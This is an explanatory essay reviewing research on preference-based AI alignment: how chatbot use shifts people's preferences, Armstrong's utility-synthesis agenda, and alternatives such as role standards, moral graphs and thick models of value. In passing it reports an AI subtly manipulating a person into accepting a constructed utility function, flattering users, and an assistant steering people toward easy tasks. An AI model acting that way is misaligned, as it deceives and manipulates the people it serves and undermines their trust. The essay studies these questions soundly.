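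Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again, but most of the gap between their AI and human groups seems to come from people becoming more willing to talk to human strangers. The group sizes suggest that about 68% of people who talked to an AI had wanted one beforehand, compared with about 62% of those who talked to a human. That share barely rose among people who talked to an AI, but fell to 45.5% among those who talked to a human.

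A month-long trial with OpenAI provides better evidence of a shift in preferences towards AI. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and analysed the 981 who met their criteria, out of 2,539 who enrolled. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human. Overall, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

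| Assigned topic | Change in share choosing an AI (percentage points) | Change in share choosing a human (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | +11.6 | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | +9.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused much of the shift. But every group used ChatGPT, and none spent the month talking to a person instead. The trial also ended with a survey asking what people would choose, so it doesn't show whether they confided less in friends or whether the change lasted.

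Even this shift may come from a change of belief. In the five-minute experiments, people who had wanted a human but got an AI rated its emotional support much more highly than they had expected to. Someone who wants comfort and discovers that an AI can provide it has changed their belief about AI, but may want comfort as much as before. To isolate a change of preference, researchers could show people what each kind of conversation is like before the month begins, then test whether their choices shift even if their beliefs stay the same.

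*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people came to enjoy other people's company less over three weeks of conversations with a flattering AI. This change would be harder to explain as learning about AI than a new opinion about basic income, so if it lasts, it would be a better example of what Franklin and colleagues feared.

### From preference science to constructive alignment

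Much of the research that Matija Franklin and colleagues called for in 2022 now exists, though it is spread across several fields. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a survey of research on how people and AI interact over time, finds that psychologists, behavioural scientists and specialists in human–computer interaction have led the work, while researchers who build language models have done little of it. The studies use randomised trials, field studies and simulated users. Franklin also co-wrote *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots. In every group, participants felt closer to the chatbot and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on.

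The ethical half of the proposal has advanced less. The main results of these experiments show how much people's views changed, but little about whether people approved of the change or of the method. Researchers could easily find out at the end of a trial like the one on basic income by revealing the covert instruction and asking people whether they still stood by their new view.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to turn meta-preferences into limits on what an AI may do. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to values, which all change as people interact with the world. An AI should try to improve a person's wellbeing within five limits:

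- It shouldn't create too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back.
- It shouldn't move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- It shouldn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, a term they take from the 2022 proposal. The proposal used it for a person's own wishes about their preferences, but in Kanwal and Tran's work designers choose the limits.

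The limits do distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. After his conversion, Bob would look back and endorse it, so the second limit alone wouldn't protect him. The fourth would, because the conversion gives him false beliefs. It could still allow a nudge to exercise, which needn't mislead Diana. But someone has to decide which beliefs are false, and the fourth limit doesn't rule out an AI changing people's tastes or attachments without misleading them.

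That job falls to the third limit, which compares the person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline:

total influence = sum over time of the gap between preferences with the AI and preferences under the baseline

Suppose the woman with the music app would choose jazz for 15%, 25% and 40% of her listening after one, two and three months. Without the app, she would have stayed at 10%. The gaps are 5, 15 and 30 points, which add up to 50. If the designers set the limit for this total at 40, the app exceeds it. But if they compare the app with a friend who loves jazz and would have brought her to 15%, 20% and 30%, the gaps add up to only 15, well within the limit.

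A second formula, meant to limit the speed of change, instead caps the size of the gap at each moment. It therefore allows sudden changes as well as gradual ones, as long as the gap stays below the cap.

Kanwal and Tran report no experiment, and they leave the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance for others to choose. They criticise Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule because an AI following it would often do nothing, but their own third limit could have a similar effect if designers set it low. The limit would also work poorly for a smoker who asks an AI to help get rid of a craving, because successful treatment is a large change in preference compared with no help. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline doesn't suit addiction. A good doctor would be a better baseline, but choosing it means deciding in advance that the smoker's wish to quit should prevail over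 the craving.

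## Can one person's conflicting preferences be combined into a utility function?

A designer who picks a good doctor as the baseline settles the smoker's conflict for them. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a research agenda for settling such conflicts using the person's own preferences. His procedure would combine all of one person's preferences at one time, including contradictory ones, into a single utility function for an AI to pursue. He estimated at least a 10% chance that this route could lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

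### From passing thoughts to a utility function

Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone values, so the agenda starts with the small mental models people use to judge situations. Someone planning a trip to the cinema may picture the film, themselves and a friend, and judge that going together is better than going alone. Armstrong calls this judgment a partial preference because it involves only a small part of the world and only some of what the person cares about.

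*Toy model piece #4*, one of a series of posts in which Armstrong worked out the details, gives his first formal definition, which he later revised. A world consists of a foreground y, which the person is thinking about, and a background z, which is everything else. The person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ if

(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every z

If someone prefers a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin, any world where they get the ice cream is better than an otherwise identical world where they get the kick.

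Armstrong accepts that counting these judgments as the person's real preferences is a normative assumption. He defends it in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*. He says that when people knowingly lie about what they want, their words differ from the option they picture as better, and that the picture is a better guide than the words.

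People have few such pictures in mind at any moment, so someone has to prompt them with questions about imagined situations. The questions must be brief, because a long one can create the preference it asks about. Even a brief one can set off a chain of reasoning. *Simple and composite partial preferences* asks whether ten firefighters should have gone into the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, given a 10% chance that all ten would die. The answer draws on several partial preferences, which the procedure would have to separate. It would also record how strongly the person feels each one, and give less weight to answers about extreme situations.

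Next, the AI has to work out what the thoughts refer to. Armstrong would test this by prediction. If a researcher thinks a pattern of brain activity means hunger, but it appears only when the person is having sex, the researcher has misread it.

The AI then separates preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow, from preferences about the person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth. It puts meta-preferences in a third group. It also extends each preference to cases the person has never considered. For example, it turns many small judgments about films and friends into a general preference about what to watch and with whom, which may have to cover a friend who attends only in virtual reality.

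Finally, the AI puts the preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Armstrong thinks identity preferences are more fragile, so he might combine them with a formula that protects the least satisfied one. Ordinary meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. For example, a vague wish to be more conventional would reduce the weight of someone's love for an unsuitable partner, but needn't cancel it. Meta-preferences about the procedure itself can also change how the AI combines the other preferences.

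The procedure is also supposed to remove the effects of false beliefs. Suppose Ana wants to date a colleague because she thinks it would make her happy and respected. The AI would record happiness and respect as her preferences. If it knew that the relationship would bring neither, it would push her away from the colleague. That makes sense if Ana cares only about those results. If she also wants the colleague's company for its own sake, the AI has discarded one of her preferences. Ana may not know which of these is true of her.

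### Four preferences and three options

Suppose the smoker's shopping assistant has found four partial preferences and can buy cigarettes as usual, buy enough for two a day, or buy none and help the smoker quit. The smoker craves a cigarette after dinner and another with coffee, so two a day would satisfy both cravings. The smoker also believes that only quitting would protect their health, and that either cutting down or quitting would save enough money.

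Each option starts with a score of 1 if it satisfies a preference and 0 if it doesn't. In the interview, Armstrong says he is using mean-max normalisation, which rescales the scores so that the best option gets 1 and the average is 0. For the health preference, the three options start with scores of 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3. Subtracting the average leaves −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, and dividing by 2/3 gives −0.5, −0.5 and 1.

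| Partial preference | Weight | As usual | Two a day | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cigarette after dinner | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| A cigarette with coffee | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Good health | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Saving money | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Two a day scores 2 + 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 2.5 and quitting scores −4 − 4 + 5 + 1 = −2, so the assistant would buy two a day.

But the smoker also has a meta-preference that cravings should count for less. If this takes 1 off the weight of each craving, quitting now wins by 2 to 0.5. If the assistant had instead merged the two cravings into one preference with a weight of 4 before applying the meta-preference, the weight would have dropped only to 3, and smoking two a day would have won.

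| Design | As usual | Two a day | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meta-preference | −0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| Meta-preference applied to each craving | −2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cravings merged first | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Cravings merged first, scores left at 0 or 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Cravings merged first, two ways to quit listed | −5 | −1 | 3 |

The last two rows change the scale. Under mean-max normalisation, the gap between the best and worst options is 3 for a craving but only 1.5 for health, because a craving is against one option while health favours only one. *Toy model piece #2* defends this difference on the grounds that a preference that rules out one option leaves all the others open, so satisfying it sacrifices little. But the ratio between the gaps grows with the number of options, and would be 100 to 1 with 101 options. The ratio also depends on how the designer divides up the options. If the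 assistant lists quitting with patches and quitting with gum separately, the gaps for cravings and health become equal and quitting wins, although the smoker's preferences haven't changed.

Armstrong says he has found no scale with all the formal properties one would want, though he says several seem acceptable. Election designers face a similar problem. Binder treats a person with conflicting values much like a group of voters, and asks when such a person can rank options consistently. In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss examine how much a voter should count if they compare only some of the options. A limited form of majority rule requires every voter to count equally, however many comparisons they make, while a different requirement leads to different weights. A designer therefore has to choose a principle before working out which weights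 follow from it.

### Why Armstrong wants an adequate answer

Armstrong doesn't expect better mathematics to reveal the correct scale, because he thinks people have no complete utility function to discover and someone has to construct one. *Preference synthesis illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the example of ranking the *Star Wars* films. His ranking didn't exist until he put it together, and in another mood he would have ranked the films quite differently, though *The Empire Strikes Back* would still have done well.

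Armstrong aims for an adequate function and distrusts elegant ones. One elegant method is to keep refining a person's preferences until they agree with the person's meta-preferences, but someone who cared about nothing would also meet that condition. Armstrong also imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate, and who wants still more compassion each time he changes. After enough rounds, this imagined self values insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally gets rid of people because they damage mountains. To prevent this, Armstrong would tie every later stage to what the person cared about at the start.

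Armstrong still wants the result to be a utility function, because he thinks other kinds of preference are less stable. Someone might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse. Once they notice they are going in circles, they will stop, and which dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects similar pressures to make people's preferences more consistent as they gain more control over their own minds. He would rather choose the final function carefully than leave it to chance.

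Armstrong accepts that small design choices could have large effects. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness and average utilitarians want the highest average. A powerful AI that weighted the two views 45 to 55 might create a very different world from one that weighted them equally. But hardly anyone drawn to both views holds them in exact proportions, so he thinks such a person should find the two worlds about equally good, provided the AI included their other preferences too. If a small change to the procedure caused a disaster, he would conclude the whole approach had failed.

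The smoker's case gives this view some support, since no version of the calculation favours smoking as usual. But a procedure that avoids disaster can still get an important decision wrong, because the choice between quitting and smoking two cigarettes a day matters a great deal to someone whose strongest preference is for good health.

### Would a bad approximation be safe?

The full utility function would depend on people's answers to millions of questions that nobody will ever ask, so a real AI could only approximate it, probably badly. Armstrong argues that even a poor approximation could avoid terrible outcomes. For example, an AI might consider ending all meaningful human contact because contact sometimes hurts. Humans can easily see that this goes against most people's preferences, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. The same reasoning applies to any other outcome that people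 would recognise as a disaster.

A commenter on the agenda questioned this because Armstrong seemed to be proposing a separate algorithm that would produce the function and give it to the AI, in which case the AI's intelligence couldn't improve the algorithm. Armstrong explained that he was assuming the AI itself would try to approximate the ideal function. His argument therefore works only if designers can make an AI aim at the ideal function, and if that function is a good definition of what the person wants.

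Even then, an AI that looks for the highest-scoring outcome may pick one that scores well only because of an error in the approximation. Armstrong thinks an AI that properly accounted for its uncertainty would act cautiously and protect anything that might be valuable, but he notes that other researchers dispute whether this is enough.

### Objections and replies

Another commenter values the existence of positive conscious experiences. To extend that preference to every possible world, an AI would need to know whether any given physical system contains a mind having such an experience. The commenter thought this was a hard philosophical problem that standard machine learning couldn't solve, and suggested working out what people do when they philosophise so that an AI could learn to do it. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belongs to the earlier step of determining what a person's concepts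 refer to, and agreed that machine learning couldn't yet solve it.

This reply does not solve the problem. Armstrong hopes to define a concept by its connotations, meaning the other things that usually go with it. For consciousness, these might include speech, facial expressions and a living body. The preference is still hardest to extend to cases where only some of these are present, such as a machine that talks about its feelings but has no face or body.

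Armstrong concedes that undefined preferences are much harder to deal with than contradictory ones. He imagines a human subspecies bred for slavery, whose members don't enjoy being slaves but strongly want to be. Most people have never needed a view on this, because slavery has nearly always involved coercion. He proposes that the AI slightly penalise worlds where familiar moral categories no longer apply, so that it steers away from them. The world of *Star Trek* would be fine, since its stories are about choices that people today understand. The penalty is a sensible precaution, though it might rule out some very good futures that are hard to imagine now.

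*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, raises two other objections. One is that people are poor guides to how an AI should combine their preferences, since "humans often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented." Armstrong limits the damage by letting ordinary meta-preferences change only weights, although meta-preferences about the procedure itself can do more. He also relies on people's other preferences, such as a strong one against killing everybody, to prevent a disastrous result. But changing the weights can still change the outcome, as when taking one point off each craving changed what the smoker's assistant would buy.

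The other objection is that methods relying on computing power could overtake Armstrong's carefully separated steps, as large models with few human-designed parts overtook hand-designed image-recognition systems. It draws on the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that such methods tend to beat those that rely on human insight. Armstrong replies that researchers could tell when an image system had succeeded, but nobody has the correct utility function to compare a result with, so more data can't show whether, for example, a procedure has oversimplified someone's preferences.

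That is a good defence of designing the final combination by hand. It works less well for the earlier steps, because a researcher can check whether a model correctly predicts how someone will judge a new situation. Armstrong has since allowed that the methods used to recognise pictures of cats might, given suitable data, learn how people model one another, but he says people's undefined preferences would remain undefined.

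A further objection is that a utility function is the wrong kind of output. One commenter imagines wanting a robot that accepts correction, and having a test that scores how well a way of making decisions meets this requirement. Because a utility function scores states of the world, the designer would have to translate the test into such a score, and the robot would have to translate the score back into decisions, with a chance of error each time. Armstrong points out that a utility function can represent almost any preference, for example by giving 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any. But he admits that something may get lost in constructing the function, which is what worried the commenter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a more general case against treating preferences as the foundation of alignment.

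Armstrong worries most about two other problems. People want to keep learning and improving morally, and he has found no full account of how they could do so once an AI has fixed their utility function. He also expects people to reject any function presented as their true preferences simply because a computer presented it. He suggests involving the person in constructing the function, and raises the possibility that an AI might subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A commenter objected that anyone who found out would trust the AI even less. Many people would also prefer not to have their preferences changed by manipulation. To serve their preferences, the AI would have to override this one.

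### A robot that sorts eggs and cubes

Armstrong tried out the procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. He invented the robot and its preferences because he couldn't find a suitable real system, and he assumed that machine learning would group similar preferences correctly. The exercise therefore tests only how the procedure combines preferences.

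Even so, the procedure gave some positions on the belt a positive value, when none should have had one because the robot disliked seeing any object move along the belt. The robot had no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor, and the procedure filled this gap by giving both places the same average value. The robot also had a meta-preference for ignoring anything that didn't involve the bins, which removed the error. A person may not have a meta-preference that corrects such errors.

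Armstrong also decided that adding up normalised preferences, as in the smoker's example, doesn't work in general. *Toy model piece #5* gives a counterexample with five preferences, but three are enough to show a problem. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and D to C, all equally strongly. Each preference gives 1 to the preferred option, −1 to the other option in the pair, and 0 to the rest. The totals are −1 for A, 0 for B, 0 for C and 1 for D, so B and C tie even though the person prefers C.

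His replacement treats each preference as a demand for a certain gap between two options. In *Toy model piece #5* he looks for the utility function that comes closest to meeting all the demands, by minimising the sum of

(gap demanded − actual gap)²

If the same three preferences each specify a gap of 1, the options get 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the tie disappears. The rule also works when the specified gaps are inconsistent. Suppose a smoker prefers two cigarettes a day to smoking as usual by 1, and quitting to two a day by 1, but prefers quitting to smoking as usual by 5. If all three preferences count equally, the best fit is 0 for smoking as usual, 2 for two a day and 4 for quitting, which misses each specified gap by 1. Armstrong would give stronger preferences more weight, which would bring the gap between quitting and smoking as usual closer to 5.

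### Extending concepts to new situations

Towards the end of the example, purple eggs and purple cubes appear on the belt. The robot could ignore them, treat them as partly red and partly blue, or put them in their own bins, and its existing preferences don't determine which is right. By 2022 Armstrong was working on this kind of problem at the company Aligned AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes concept extrapolation as extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. His favourite example of a successful extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

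Aligned AI published a test of whether an AI can find more than one interpretation of its training data, using pictures of faces. In the training pictures, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and the others have "sad". An AI could learn to sort the pictures by expression or by the word, and the training data can't show which one the designers meant. When the AI later sees smiling faces marked "sad", it should produce both interpretations as candidates.

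Armstrong thinks it is harder to get the right interpretation onto the list of candidates than to choose it from the list. An AI that was unsure which candidate was right could combine them cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of the scores they give each outcome. With two candidates, an outcome that scored 50 on both would then beat one that scored 99 on one and 1 on the other, although both outcomes total 100.

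Caution doesn't help if the candidates are exact opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, wants a high bank balance. His behaviour so far also fits wanting a high balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Armstrong would dismiss the second interpretation because human values don't generally flip for no reason, and because people say they don't want theirs to. He acknowledges that using their statements as evidence requires assumptions about how people's words relate to their values. The face test avoids this difficulty because its designers know which features they put in the pictures.

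Some recent research addresses individual steps of the agenda. Asano and colleagues trained a language model, Cross-Centaur, to predict people's choices in one task from their choices in another, which is close to the step of extending preferences. But researchers would still have to separate preferences from mistakes before combining the preferences.

Other researchers work on combining the preferences of different people. Armstrong treats this as a separate problem in *Combining individual preference utility functions*, partly because many people have preferences about how others should live. George and Ozaki, in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025), use formal logic to define a middle ground between people who disagree, for instance about whom to save in a trolley problem. Their method starts from explicit statements of the form "I prefer a to b", whereas Armstrong's would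 first have to find such statements in a person's thoughts.

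## What could an AI aim at instead of satisfying preferences?

RLHF and Armstrong's procedure both aim to find out what people prefer and then build an AI that satisfies those preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that this is the wrong aim for an AI with a broad job. They call the usual approach preferentist and divide it into four theses.

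| Thesis | Main objection |
|---|---|
| People act roughly as if maximising a utility function | People make systematic mistakes, and a utility function leaves out their reasons |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility, so an AI should too | An agent can be rational with gaps in its ranking, and consistent preferences can still be cruel |
| An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change, vary with the situation and may be harmful |
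| An AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | People share no scale for combining them, and a single AI that did the job would hold enormous power |

Few researchers would defend all four without qualification, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most alignment methods assume at least two. That fits the audit of alignment papers, most of which used preferences as a stand-in for values.

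They suggest replacing noisy rationality with the assumption that people make good use of limited time and attention. An AI would then treat a purchase someone had considered for a week as better evidence of what they value than one made in a hurry. They hope this assumption will rule out the absurd planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and it may, because it is the kind of normative assumption the theorem calls for. It would help less with a smoker who has thought about quitting for years and still buys cigarettes every Friday.

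### Choices with no common measure

Suppose Nadia can stay in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, or take a job in a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better. They aren't equally good either, because then an extra £500 a year would make the job abroad better, and it doesn't. Freedom and security are incommensurable for her, meaning she has no common unit for measuring both. A utility function can't represent this gap in her ranking, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

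Such gaps may be common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

The traditional reply is that a person with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose Nadia has the job abroad at £30,000. Someone offers to let her swap it for staying at home, and since she prefers neither, she may accept. They then offer her the same job at £29,500. She has no preference between that and staying, so she may accept again. If she does, she has a worse version of what she started with, and the swaps could continue until the salary was gone.

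Nadia can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the job at £30,000, so she refuses it at £29,500. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit this reply to Thornley, and cite a general version by Petersen that protects any agent with incomplete preferences.

The rule does make her choices depend on her past. Someone with the same preferences and options as Nadia who had never held the first offer could take the job at £29,500. Gustafsson's defence of the exploitation argument relies on the principle that a rational person considers only what lies ahead. That may be a good principle in general, but Nadia loses no money by breaking it.

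Gaps in an AI's preferences might even make it safer. An assistant that added up its rewards across all its tasks would have a reason to talk people into giving it easy tasks. An assistant with no preference between futures with different tasks would lack that incentive but could still try to do each task well. In 2024 the researchers didn't know how to build such an assistant at scale.

### The case for keeping utility functions

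An AI needs a compact way to store preferences. A list of every comparison would be impossibly long and wouldn't cover options that nobody had compared.

Designers could try scoring each option separately for freedom and security, and having the AI prefer one option to another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Staying might score (9, 2), moving (3, 8) and moving with a small rise in salary (3, 8.1). The rise improves the move without making it better than staying, which matches Nadia's view. But under the same rule, neither (9, 2) nor (8.9, 8) is preferred to the other, although almost anyone would give up so little freedom to escape poverty. To choose sensibly, the AI needs a rate of exchange between freedom and security, which a utility function supplies.

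People also accept such rates in everyday tasks, such as weighing quality against price in a supermarket. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single score can work well for a narrow task, but they object to using one across a person's whole life.

There is a theoretical case too. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result about decisions made for a group. Suppose the AI and everyone it serves meet the conditions for having a utility function and hold the same beliefs about what is likely. Suppose also that the AI prefers anything that everyone prefers. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

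U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should consider each equally likely. A more basic problem is that a person with gaps in their ranking, like Nadia, has no U to put into the sum.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI with the standards that suit its role, such as driver or assistant. They think RLHF already does something like this, although developers describe it as matching preferences. Raters mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, so their ratings are evidence about a standard rather than what they would personally enjoy.

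In their account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone values. It puts a person's values ahead of that person's passing requests, refuses to harm others and leaves hard choices to the person. It might explain visa rules and living costs to Nadia, but it wouldn't steer her towards either country.

It is less clear what an AI should do for a smoker. A good shopkeeper sells the cigarettes, but a good doctor advises against them. An AI that does the shopping and also gives health advice has two standards to follow, and someone has to decide which role takes priority.

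The researchers want the people affected to negotiate such standards. Their approach is broadly contractualist, meaning a rule gets its authority from fair agreement. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favour allowing it, but a negotiated rule might give the copyright holders a veto. For harmful content, developers might give most weight to the people it hurts.

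Li warns that negotiation through participatory methods could worsen existing inequalities, because the result depends on whether a society has the means to run the process well.

### Learning the rules of a society

In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025), a scholar of law and economics, also rejects extracting preferences from people's heads and putting them into a model. Hadfield argues that groups work out together what is acceptable, through conversation as well as courts, and keep changing their minds. An AI trained on one month's mask rules during the COVID pandemic would soon have been out of date.

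Hadfield's example is a robot trained to carry boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its training didn't cover vases. A worker paid a dollar a box walks round the vase, even though nobody mentioned vases to him either, because he can imagine losing pay or his reputation if he broke it.

Hadfield calls this ability normative competence. An AI that had it could work out the rules of an unfamiliar community, partly by watching what people punish. Punishment can reveal even "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. At the time of the talk, Hadfield's lab was testing whether AI agents learned a group's rules better if they paid special attention to punishment.

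Written principles alone wouldn't be enough. A constitution can guarantee due process, but courts have to decide what that requires in each case. Hadfield therefore suggests involving juries of ordinary citizens in AI alignment.

The danger is that a society's rules may be terrible. An AI that learned from punishment in a slave-owning society would learn to return people who escaped. Hadfield separates predicting what a society approves of from asking what it should approve of, and leaves the second question to the society's institutions, which is little help when those institutions need to change.

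A listener also worried that institutions could drift further from what people want if AI agents ran them, because the need for human staff has always limited that drift. Hadfield replied that AI can follow human institutions without taking part in them. But obedient AI staff could make it easier for officials to ignore the public, even if no AI ever voted or sat on a jury.

### How to build a moral graph

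In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define a value more narrowly than usual, as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy counts as part of a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

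They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and asked them how ChatGPT should respond to one of three questions. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion and another from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework. The third was about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6.

GPT-4 then interviewed each participant. If someone answered with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan protected, or what they had paid attention to when facing a similar choice in their own life. It used the answers to write a values card, with a title and a list of things to attend to. One card, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. GPT-4 also merged cards that expressed the same value.

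To compare two values, participants read a story by GPT-4 about a person who moved from one to the other, and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers count a new value as wiser if the person no longer needs the old one in that situation, because the new one captures what mattered about it or balances it against other concerns. In the homework case, participants judged curiosity wiser than discipline, but judged neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other.

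When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one and labelled it with the situation. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the winning values, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself has many arrows pointing to it. Suppose participants judge A wiser than five other values, and B wiser than A. Counting arrows, A wins by five to one. With PageRank's usual settings, each value starts with one point and passes on 85% of its score, so

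A = 1 + 0.85 × 5 = 5.25

B = 1 + 0.85 × 5.25 ≈ 5.46

B wins narrowly. But if A had beaten seven other values, it would score 6.95 and B would score 6.91, so A would come first even though participants had judged B wiser.

### What the American participants thought

The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. About 89% felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value beside one that others thought wiser and one that others thought less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. An appendix describes what seems to be the same figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value over their own. That is a stronger claim, since people can accept a ranking as fair and still prefer their own value.

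Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that the graph would bring expertise to the top without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them. As more people took part, this value rose to the top when ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is one value in one scenario, from about 13 conversations.

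Participants also chose from a mixed list the values they thought wise for their question. They picked cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other two questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the values apply widely. But a moral graph is supposed to record which values suit which situations, and these participants hardly seemed to distinguish between the situations.

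The stories are a bigger weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The story about homework includes a factual claim, that curiosity can drive achievement more powerfully than discipline alone. A participant who believed this might vote for curiosity without changing any values. Showing other participants an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction would help reveal how much the storytelling matters.

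One published interview also went badly. A participant wrote that the girl "would be committing murder" and, after several questions, received a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She approved it for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considered a false religion would violate her own faith. GPT-4 told her that the card was about ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, but the researchers were building a single graph to guide a model that everyone would use.

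Nobody had trained a model on the graph when the paper appeared. In December 2025, a paper that all three researchers helped write still described such training as something developers could do.

### Thick models of value

That later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), proposes aligning AI together with the companies, markets and governments around it, because a well-aligned AI can still do harm when it works for a badly aligned company. For example, a platform measures a person's wish for connection as daily users, advertisers then measure it as ad views, and markets as quarterly revenue, with some of the original wish lost at each stage.

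They criticise written principles as well as preferences. Suppose a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. "Be helpful" could mean supplying the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas. The principle doesn't specify which, so the AI may interpret it differently next time.

Their alternative is a "thick" model of value. Philosophers call "good" a thin concept and "honest" a thick one, because "honest" describes an action as well as praising it. A thick model similarly contains more than a ranking, and sets conditions for what can count as a value or norm. The paper groups these conditions under four headings:

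- Subject: a value must be part of living well, and not just a means to something else, as wealth is.
- Practice: a norm must be one that a community really follows.
- Function: a norm might have to help people live together, or a value to hold up from several points of view.
- Improvement: a new value must correct or complete an older one.

A craving for nicotine would probably fail the first condition. But a smoker may also enjoy a nightly cigarette with an old friend, and a thick model could record the companionship separately from the cigarette. An assistant using that model might suggest another way to spend the evening with the friend.

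Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how people can speak without telling them what to say. The comparison makes the conditions sound more neutral than they are. For example, some believers obey God in order to be saved. A designer who took that literally would classify obedience as a means and leave it out, and many of those believers would feel that the AI had ignored what mattered most to them.

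One of the ambitious uses proposed for thick models is an AI intermediary that would pay a gym for its members' lasting vitality instead of their subscriptions. Somebody would have to measure vitality, which would give the gym a reason to raise members' scores by the cheapest means, even if their vitality didn't improve. The paper lists "still mostly theoretical" among the problems with thick models.

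### Would stated axioms be better?

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue against training an AI on observed human behaviour unless strictly necessary. They prefer to state the axioms the AI should follow, or to examine and correct the model after training.

Their main argument is that many errors don't shrink as the sample grows. Some people refuse to answer, some tend to agree with whatever they read, and some favour the first option on a list. If a company hires only contractors to rate answers, hiring ten times as many gives it a more precise estimate of what contractors like, but not of what other people like. AI can also influence the preferences being measured. A rater who has used chatbots for years may prefer answers that sound like a chatbot, so developers are measuring their own influence.

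The researchers argue that people are better at stating principles than at following them. Most accept transitivity, for example, but many break it when they face a lot of options. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, an AI could infer that they prefer tea to water without asking. This guarantees a consistent record but hides any contradiction. If the person would have chosen water over tea, one of the earlier answers may have been wrong, and the AI would not detect the mistake.

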